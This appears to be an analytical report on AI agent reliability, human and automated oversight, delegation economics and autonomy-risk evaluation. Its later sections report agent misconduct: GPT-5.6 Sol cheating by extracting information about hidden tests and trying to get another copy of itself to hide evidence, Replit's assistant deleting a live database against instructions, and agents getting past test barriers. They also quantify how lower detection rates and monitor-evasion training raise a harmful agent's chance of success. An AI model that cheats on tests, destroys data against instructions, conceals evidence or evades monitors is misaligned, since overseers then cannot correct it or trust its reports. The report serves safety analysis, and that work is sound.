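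Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall miss rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

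*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who return to an agent after it has finished. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. With the standard display of the agent's steps, they judged 73% correctly and took almost four minutes per answer. The researchers then tried a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Accuracy was 77%, and people found errors faster.

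The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display led to two fewer false alarms but no fewer misses, and people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6). One reason may be that the new display was based on the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement.

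By the odds formula, these reviewers roughly doubled the odds of a good answer, close to the 2.5-fold improvement from GPT-5.5 on software engineering. The tasks differ too much to rank the two, but both results are far below 99. Doctors may do no better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

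Review takes a lot of time even when it works. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how much time AI saves, uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If an expert reviews every output, the work can't go more than 3.7 times faster, however good the AI becomes. In code review, human reviewers also exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026).

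Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same limitation across research on human oversight. Participants had little at stake, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work. But they also faced far more errors than a user of a good agent would, which probably made them more careful.

### Whether attention falls as agents improve

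Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But in a controlled study by Anthropic, reported by the website Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

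An automatic monitor, a classifier that blocks commands before they run, stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default on most plans, so it had an interest in this comparison. In Anthropic's own benchmark, the miss rate was 17% on real cases where the agent overstepped, and the false alarm rate was 0.4%, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on server-maintenance tasks with instructions that ranged from specific to vague. The classifier setup missed 81% of the actions that should have been stopped and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. A monitor's miss rate on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of its miss rate on another.

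People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people labelling images missed the target more often as it became rarer. Combining several people's judgments usually helped, but in one study, when only 10% of images contained the target, it made misses more common. When each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority vote misses it more often than a single reviewer would. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a related result by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI becomes more accurate.

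Even a single success may make people less likely to fix the next silent defect. In the coding experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people.

Checking a better agent less is not always a mistake, however. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of an error that gets through. If q is the chance that a draft is wrong, κ the average time needed to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it and c the cost of missing it (all in minutes), the best time to spend checking is

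V = κ · ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

When q, the chance that a draft is wrong, is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q† is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 20 minutes on a draft with a 50% chance of being wrong and 12 minutes on one with a 10% chance. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the accepted work more reliable until its error rate falls below q†.

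Trusting the agent too much makes the work worse. If the reviewer believes the agent is wrong a tenth as often as it really is, ten times as many errors get through, provided the true error rate is high enough that the reviewer still checks. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up each of the nine figures in a financial brief. When Lijo correctly told it that 30% of drafts contained an error, no errors got through. When told that only 3% did, it looked up seven fewer figures on average and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. An AI reviewer can therefore also check less when it is told the agent rarely makes mistakes, at least when its instructions set out the costs of checking, as these did.

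No study here followed the same reviewers as their agents improved, but usage data suggest that people supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. With experience this rises to over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber, but users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of the apparent drop in attention may be a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

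### What this supports for monitoring design

No checker tested here comes close to raising an agent's reliability from 50% to 99%, so monitoring should focus on the failures that would do the most damage if missed. The evidence supports checks at four points.

**Checks during the run.** A check at the end is too late to prevent side effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising agents while they work, because reviewing outputs alone misses too much. Early checks can also save computing time, since the first mistake in the failed terminal runs typically came around step 7 of 24, and further mistakes tended to follow.

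The main drawback of live monitoring is false alarms, which add up over a run. A monitor that wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless actions will interrupt about 12% of good 33-step runs. At 2% per action, it will interrupt about half. Stopping at every suspected error would add to these interruptions, so it makes sense to reserve stops for actions that could do harm. Monitoring seems to need little extra computing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says it may have a small effect on token use, cost and delay. The benefit for ordinary mistakes is less certain, because the six judges and Scout read finished runs, while a live monitor has to decide after seeing only part of a run.

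**Approval before irreversible actions.** Human approval is most useful before actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending a payment or emailing a customer. If an agent often asks about other actions too, people are likely to read these requests less carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, according to Hyrax. The difference suggests that people will think carefully about a few larger decisions, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

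Approval takes time as well as attention, and an agent working overnight may sit idle until morning waiting for it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing approval rules through permissions and gates that the agent can't waive, but someone has to set these up and maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly notes that sandboxes are safe but need configuring for each new capability. Backups can reduce the number of approvals, because actions that the operator can reverse don't need approval.

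To check an agent's report, a reviewer needs a log of the run and tests that the agent could not see or edit. A display that repeats the agent's own account can mislead the reviewer, as with the green ticks in the web-browsing study. Tests should also target the requirements most likely to go wrong, as the charge and equal refund did in the billing task.

Someone who knows the task has to write those tests. In Lijo's model, if better evidence, such as test results, halves the average time needed to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts that go out wrong halves to 0.42%. The best checking time for a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong also falls, from 12 minutes to 8.

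**Random audits of accepted runs.** Flags don't show what a checker missed, so someone also has to examine runs it accepted. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the benefit in a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments. When AI detection of errors fell from perfect to 60%, the number of jurisdictions reaching their target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases, but only from 27 to 25 if they also reviewed unflagged ones.

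Audits take the most time of these checks when the required reliability is high. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule that about 3/q audits in a row must find no failures to show with 95% confidence that at most a share q of runs fail. For a 1% failure rate, that means 299 audits, or about 540 hours at GDPval's 109 minutes each. If auditors miss failures as often as the people in the web-browsing study did, they would need about 550 audits that find no failures to support the same claim.

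An operator could measure how often its auditors miss failures by planting known ones among the runs they examine. This would also make failures less rare, which might keep auditors more alert. But planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured miss rate could be too low.

Audits can also show when routine checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's experiment, a cheaper model's 140 financial briefs contained no errors of its own. That put its error rate below about 2%, and a full check paid for itself only at 4.5% or higher. Adding an AI reviewer to that model cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model do the work alone, and the reviewer found nothing to correct.

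## What the gap means for delegation

Whether to use an agent that falls far short of 99% reliability depends on how much a success would help on the task and how much harm a failure would do.

### A rule for handing over a task

Delegation pays when the expected value of a success exceeds the expected cost of running the agent, checking its work and dealing with its failures:

s·V > R + C + (1 − s) · ((1 − m)·A + m·L)

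Here, s is the agent's chance of success, V the value of a success, R the cost of a run, C the cost of a check and m the check's miss rate. A failure that the check catches costs A, and one that it misses costs L. If a person would otherwise do the job, V is the working time that a success saves, and A and L include only the costs of a failure beyond those of doing the job by hand. The rule leaves out false alarms, which waste good results.

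The table applies it to two jobs that would each take a person eight hours and that the agent completes half the time. One is speeding up a program that already has thorough tests, and the other is moving customer records from one live database to another. The hours are illustrative.

| | Speeding up tested code | Migrating live records |
|---|---|---|
| Time a success saves (V) | 8 hours | 8 hours |
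| Running the agent (R) | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Checking (C) | 0.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Share of failures the check misses (m) | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of a caught failure (A) | 0 | 10 hours |
| Cost of a missed failure (L) | 4 hours | 500 hours |
| **Expected result at 50% success** | **2.9 hours gained** | **54 hours lost** |
| **Success rate needed to break even** | **17%** | **97%** |

A person can check the code by running the tests and timing the program, and can throw away a bad version. To check the records, someone has to compare old and new entries by hand. Restoring the old database loses whatever staff entered in the meantime, and an error that gets through can produce wrong bills for weeks. The 97% is close to the 98% METR gives for such tasks.

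An operator can often change these figures without a better agent. Suppose the agent rehearses the migration on a copy, and a script compares every record before anyone switches over. If checking takes an hour and misses 5% of failures, and the failures it catches leave nothing to restore, the agent needs a success rate of 79%. For an agent that succeeds 50% of the time, the script would have to catch about 99% of failures.

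The hardest number to estimate is usually the loss from a missed failure. Lijo avoids guessing it by calculating how large the loss would have to be before using the tool stopped being worthwhile. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to correct. In an older experiment that Lijo reanalyses, consultants using GPT-4 on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without it, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

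The rule's result also depends on whose effort and losses it counts. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check, and who redoes the task after finding an error. In its main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The paper's formula implies that delegation yields more correct work than doing the task by hand only if the worker catches at least 38% of the AI's errors. A small difference in checking skill can change the worker's best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, with or without checks. Because the worker does the checking but the employer may bear most of the losses from errors, a rational worker can delegate too much and check too little.

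### Whether 50% is enough

The case for 50% starts from the average cost of a success. If failed runs do no harm and checks are cheap and accurate, this is the cost of one run and one check, divided by the success rate. Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% then only about halves the cost, and an agent that succeeds one time in ten is still worth running if the result is valuable enough.

Much research fits this description. Most experiments produce little of value, a few matter a great deal, and a researcher can run experiments in a sandbox with a fixed budget. Some results are also easy to recognise, such as a program that runs faster or a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. An employer who waited for 99% reliability before using agents on such work would lose most of the benefit.

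The argument needs two qualifications. Retries help only on tasks the agent sometimes solves, and GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so the user has to know when to stop retrying. Research results also often build on one another, and if a conclusion depends on four earlier results, each with a 50% chance of being right, all four will be right only about 6% of the time unless someone checks them along the way. Those checks can be hard too. In Epoch AI's test of new training methods, both models' write-ups made weak results look strong.

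Epoch AI published the opposing case in May 2025, in the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* The best models could then complete hour-long software tasks about half the time, yet people still wrote their own emails. The essay gives three reasons for this gap. First, time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. A similar analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Second, real work often needs success rates of 95% or more, and a simple extrapolation put the 99% horizon at that time under a minute. Third, jobs depend on context. To answer an email about a project, an AI has to know what was said in an earlier conversation, and there may be no written record of it.

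The essay discounts METR's data on human failure, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up. Its author is less sure what success rate most work needs, and admits that this uncertainty weakens the argument.

Models have improved a great deal since then. If a model's 50% horizon is 27 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, a logistic curve puts its 95% horizon at about 53 minutes. That is still a thirtieth of the 50% horizon, and it applies only to tasks like METR's. METR adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work an agent can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix.

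### Checking compared with doing

The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind, and what matters is how long the work takes to check compared with doing it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for this across 44 occupations. In its simplest scenario, an expert lets the AI try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. Trying the AI first saves time only if its success rate is higher than the time for running and reviewing it divided by the time for doing the job by hand.

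A GPT-5 run took about 4.5 minutes, reviewing it took an expert 109 minutes, and doing the job took the expert 404 minutes, so delegating saves time only if the model succeeds more than 28% of the time. GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39% of the time, enough to make the expert 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time and would have slowed the expert down. Both models are old, but the same calculation applies to newer ones. A model that succeeds half the time would make the expert 1.3 times as fast. At that success rate, the expert would be 1.9 times as fast if a review took four minutes, and 0.8 times as fast if it took 300.

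An agent with a 50% success rate therefore saves time whenever running and checking take less than half as long as doing the job, provided that the check catches every failure and that failures do no harm. But failures can do harm even in office work. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which is at most about 1.8% of all its results. The single-try scenario saves 44 minutes per task. If reviewers missed all the catastrophic results, that saving would disappear once each one led to about 40 hours of lost time.

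The time and money needed for a check vary far more than these examples suggest. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' actions, notes that a check written as code takes microseconds, whereas an AI judge takes seconds and requires a paid model call. But someone has to decide which requirements code can check, and the paper finds that language models do this badly, some sending too much to code and others too much to judges.

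Neither side has measured what share of valuable work is quick to check. GDPval's reviews took 27% as long as the work, but the reviewers were graders, not people about to rely on the result. If that ratio is typical, an agent that succeeds half the time can already speed up an expert who reviews everything, but it is far too unreliable to use without review.

### Splitting a long task into pieces

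People often advise breaking a long task into short ones because agents do better on short tasks. The benefit comes from checking each piece and retrying the ones that fail. Splitting the task doesn't by itself change the chance of success. If a task with a 50% chance of success consists of ten equally difficult and independent pieces, each piece succeeds 93.3% of the time, and the chance that all ten succeed is still 50%.

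| | Ten pieces | Whole task at once |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 50% |
| One retry after a perfect check | 96% | 75% |
| One retry after a check that catches 80% of failures | 84% | 70% |

Splitting also reduces the work repeated in retries. With a perfect check, the agent redoes about 7% of the work on average, compared with 50% if it has to repeat the whole task. But with the 80% check, most of the remaining failures go undetected. About 13% of all tasks end with every piece accepted but at least one wrong.

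Real checks can be much weaker. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measured one in a commercial AI business analyst made by the author's own company. After the agent edited a spreadsheet, separate software recalculated it and a small model compared the values with the request. The check caught about 20% of failures, and the system fixed about three quarters of those. At these rates, a task split into ten pieces would succeed only 56% of the time. When the model that had written the spreadsheet also did the comparison, the system rescued two tasks instead of six.

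Dastidar also gives a formula for the chance that a piece is right after one round of checking:

p′ = p·(1 − f·b) + (1 − p)·c·r

Here p is the chance that the piece was right at first, c the share of errors caught, r the share of caught errors that get fixed, f the share of good pieces wrongly flagged, and b the chance that trying to correct a good piece breaks it. With p at 93.3% and the measured values of c and r, the check does more harm than good once f·b exceeds about 1.1%. Flagging 5% of good pieces and breaking a quarter of those would be enough. Dastidar observed no good pieces being broken this way, but most pieces are good, so a careless repair step has many chances to break one.

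*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for splitting. Language models solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made separate model calls until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. By the paper's formula, a model that is right 99% of the time per move would finish the puzzle without error about 34% of the time with a three-vote lead and 99% of the time with a four-vote lead.

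This worked because the researchers knew the steps in advance, and because no wrong move was more likely than the right one. Voting makes results worse when a model usually makes the same mistake. Nobody can trivially split METR's tasks this way, so finding the right pieces is a large part of the job. Good pieces may also fail to fit together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents often produce plans that meet most of the individual constraints but fail as a whole.

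### When retries fail or damage stays

The 96% assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. This is optimistic, because a piece that has failed once is probably harder than average. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a scaffold that splits long tasks and checks the results. Of 104 tasks, 95 passed its check on the first attempt, but repair succeeded on only six of the other nine. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks near its horizon, a second run would succeed after only about 17% of failures.

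| Chance that a retry succeeds | Perfect check | Check that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 93%, as for a first attempt | 96% | 84% |
| 67%, as in OneDayAgent | 80% | 73% |
| 17%, as for GPT-5 near its horizon | 56% | 55% |

In the last row, splitting loses almost all its benefit, and a better check hardly helps. The short pieces of a long task may not behave like GPT-5's two-hour tasks, but the comparison suggests changing something before a retry. The operator can pass on the error message, use a different model or give the failed piece to a person.

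The calculation also assumes that a failed piece does no irreversible damage. If one in ten failed pieces did, the 96% would fall to 90%. If half did, it would fall to 70%, and if all did, to the original 50%.

A retry can also repeat an action that already went through, such as a payment whose confirmation never arrived. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that checks the outside system's state before retrying. The wrapper cut duplicated actions to between 0% and 20%, depending on the fault level. A version that checked but never retried did about as well, so most of the benefit came from checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that saving the agent's own state in a local checkpoint does not make it safe to repeat an action on an outside system.

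Splitting a task can even make recovery more expensive when later pieces depend on earlier ones. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) reports that retrying only the failed piece cut the cost of retries by 51.7% compared with leaving the task whole. But a fixed sequence of pieces raised that cost by 80.5% in one case, because a failure forced the system to rerun other pieces.

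### What safety engineering adds

Industries that run dangerous machinery have long accepted less failure where the consequences are worse. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but tolerates minor faults far more often. Standards for industrial control systems also require lower failure probabilities where a failure would do more harm. The delegation rule applies the same principle on a small scale. It allowed the agent to fail 83% of the time on the code but only 3% of the time on the records.

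A second practice is to limit what a system can do when it goes wrong. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. Restricting access matters because an agent can violate its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Denying the assistant permission to delete the database would have prevented this.

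Restrictions can reduce performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, on a test of agents exposed to malicious text, one defence that controls which actions can be triggered by outside data reduced completed tasks from 84% to 77%. In the delegation rule, this lowers s slightly and may lower L a lot. That would be worthwhile for the live records but probably not for code in a sandbox.

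Trust should also grow in stages. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an agent meet minimum standards of consistency and safety in a sandbox before it works on live systems, and that the standards rise with its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but still be unacceptable without that review.

Audit evidence goes out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that a change of model, prompt or tool calls for retesting whatever it affects. At ten audits a week, the 299 needed to support a claim of 99% reliability would take about seven months, and leading models now change faster than that. An operator who wants to rely on such evidence may have to stay on an older model, even though the newer one may well be better.

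Finally, safety engineers plan for recovery because they assume some failures will get past every barrier. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring how long it takes to detect and repair a failure, and how often a rollback works. For the live records, that means rehearsing the restoration before the migration, since an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete when the operator needs it.

The comparison with aviation and nuclear power fails in several ways. Classical reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that none of these terms is settled for AI agents. People disagree about whether a correct result reached by an unsafe route is a failure, nobody can list every request and web page an agent will encounter, and the software around the agent keeps changing. A figure such as one failure in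 a billion hours would have no clear meaning for an agent, and demonstrating it by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

Nuclear engineers deal with such rare events by modelling how individual parts fail and combining the probabilities. This works when they understand the parts and know which ones fail independently. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model's training leads to its errors, and a backup agent built on the same model may fail on the same task. Agents, unlike valves, can also search for another route when something blocks them, and they have got past the barriers around their tests.

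In other respects, the aviation analogy is too strict. If an agent fails at speeding up code, a programmer can restore the code from a copy and try again, but an airline cannot undo a crash. Aviation's standards make sense for agents whose failures are irreversible. Applying them to every task would rule out much useful work in which a failed run wastes a few minutes.

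## What failure rates imply for claims about autonomy risk

AI companies, evaluators and forecasters also use time horizons to judge whether agents could cause a catastrophe. They make three claims that are easy to confuse: that an agent could carry out a long harmful plan, that agents could speed up AI research, and that agents could do harm by failing at ordinary work. A high failure rate makes the harmful plan less likely to succeed and accidents in ordinary work more common. It hinders research less, at least where failed experiments use few resources.

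### How time horizons enter risk claims

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, before its release. METR considered two developments that could lead to an AI takeover: AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people.

The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months, using the 97.5th percentile of its projections and assuming that OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally for 60 days. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR raised to a ceiling of 20 hours to allow for other ways of extrapolating. An agent below that ceiling would fail most of the time at tasks such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. METR concluded that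 neither development was likely.

A 50% horizon suits this kind of argument because it is the best-measured point on the curve and a lenient standard. An agent that succeeds at a task less than half the time can't do it dependably. METR used the 80% horizon, which it thought was probably under two hours, to argue that the model was unlikely to have sabotaged the evaluation itself. Sophisticated sabotage has to work reliably, because a failed attempt may leave evidence.

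METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are a rough check on the projection. In June 2026, METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, below the ceiling, when it counted cheating as failure. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the runs with cheating, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. In some runs, the model cheated by using its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

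METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when judging whether the work is usable, but less sense when setting an upper limit on danger, because a harmful plan might require the same skill at getting around restrictions.

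After a model's release, evaluators can also look at what it has done in use. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, citing its own later tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

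Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so it doesn't directly involve a reliability level. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task tests have saturated, so they would be of limited use here. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

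METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

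Forecasters have used time horizons more directly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used the 50% horizon for a forecast because it gives the best-measured trend. The *AI 2027* figures that Naam criticises are 80% horizons. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, that level is more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review.

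The AI Futures Project's latest forecast relies mainly on evidence other than failure rates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They extrapolate from how much AI speeds up research, how much of the work it automates, and its "research taste", or judgment about research. Failure rates affect the forecast only indirectly, through how fast research goes after people and other agents have dealt with the failures.

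### Why the three claims need different evidence

A long harmful plan can fail because the agent makes mistakes or because people stop it. In its 2025 assessment, METR argued that rogue replication would require an agent to carry out complex operations reliably while avoiding law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams. A high failure rate on ordinary software tasks, where nobody is working against the agent, is therefore evidence that it would struggle to do this.

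How reliable agents must be to speed up research depends on how large a speed-up someone is worried about. METR doubted that agents would soon make research ten times as fast, because reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas. If people have to review everything, that work can't go ten times as fast, but it could still go twice as fast, since GDPval's review times would allow a speed-up of up to 3.7 times.

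Substantial acceleration can therefore begin while agents still need close checking, a possibility that METR said Anthropic's February report had overlooked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that this has happened. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up. The same conversion gives 1.2 to 2.4 for the full range.

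The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers' own impressions are also unreliable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, though the developers believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is better evidence about self-reports than about current agents.

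Writing more code also doesn't necessarily speed up research in proportion. In a post that some of his METR colleagues disagree with, Kwa considers the case where the rest of the work can't go any faster. If coding takes half of a researcher's time in that case, even instant coding would only double the pace.

Low reliability slows research more when each failure uses more time or computing. An agent can discard a hundred bad experiments that each take a minute, but a mistake in a long training run may waste weeks of computing. Choosing a research direction is also risky because, as Newsroom America notes, it can take a long time to find out whether the choice was right. Forecasts that extrapolate from quick experiments may therefore overstate how much agents will speed up the rest of research.

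In ordinary work, the harm comes from unreliability. The expected number of harmful failures is the number of runs times the failure rate times the share of failures that do harm. People can limit the number of runs by not delegating, so an agent that nobody trusts does little damage. The danger is greatest when an agent is good enough for people to use widely but still fails often.

Better agents can also cause more accidents in total if they are used more. Suppose a company makes 100,000 runs a year with an agent that fails half the time, then switches to one that fails 10% of the time and makes a million runs a year. Its annual failures double from 50,000 to 100,000. The 2026 break-ins at outside organisations also show that an agent can do harm while trying to complete an assigned task, without any long plan of its own.

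### Whether unreliable agents are safe

One argument for safety is that a long plan needs many steps to go right. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the plan, it will complete a 100-step plan only 0.6% of the time. But if mistakes do no lasting damage and the agent can retry each failed step once, its chance rises to 78%. If people notice half of the failed steps and stop the agent when they do, the chance falls to 7%. Whether unreliability protects anyone therefore depends heavily on whether people notice the failures.

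The same is true when an agent can repeat the whole plan. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and people notice each failed attempt with probability d and then stop the agent. If they don't notice, it tries again. The chance Q that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

Q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) · Q

The first term is success on this attempt, and the second is an unnoticed failure followed by another try. Solving for Q gives

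Q = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of success per attempt | 90% of failures noticed | 50% noticed | 10% noticed | 1% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

An agent that fails 99 times in 100 has a 2% chance of succeeding before anyone notices a failure if people detect half of its failures, but a 50% chance if they detect one in 100. The odds of succeeding before detection, Q/(1 − Q), equal the odds of success on a single attempt divided by the detection rate d. Halving the detection rate therefore helps the agent as much as doubling its odds of success on each attempt.

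This model leaves out several things that matter:

- Attempts may not be independent. If an agent can always carry out one plan in 100 and never the others, retries add nothing, and its chance on a random plan stays at 1%. GPT-5's mixed results on METR's tasks suggest that the truth is often somewhere in between.
- The agent may learn from its failures, which would raise p. People may also become more suspicious after several odd events, which would raise d.
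- The number of attempts may be limited. With p and d both at 1%, an agent allowed only ten attempts has a 9% chance of success instead of 50%.
- People may stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, or they may notice a failure too late to prevent the next one. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document its agent's Medicare breach.

The model also assumes that the agent is trying to do harm, so it doesn't estimate the chance that harm will occur. In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR focused on capability because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. It expects alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) to matter more as models improve.

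Some evidence suggests that unreliable agents are easier to catch. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes tests in which a model tried to solve a mathematics problem secretly while working on a biology problem. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were better at detecting the secret work when it took more text or when the model was less likely to solve the mathematics problem. If this holds more widely, low reliability helps twice, because the agent is less likely to succeed (low p) and more likely to be caught (high d). Both advantages would shrink as agents improve.

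Better monitors could offset some of that loss. METR found that models with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors. The outcome depends on whether a company uses a strong enough monitor and whether training has taught the agent to evade it. In one test, a small model learned to fool a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o after being trained directly against it.

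METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had found cases of cheating and concealment, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Which horizon matters for a harmful plan

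Neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon sets a safe limit if an agent can make repeated attempts. If a company notices half of all failed attempts and wants to keep the agent's chance of succeeding before detection below 5%, the agent's chance of success per attempt has to stay below about 2.6%. The company therefore needs to know the agent's 2.6% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 2.6% of the time.

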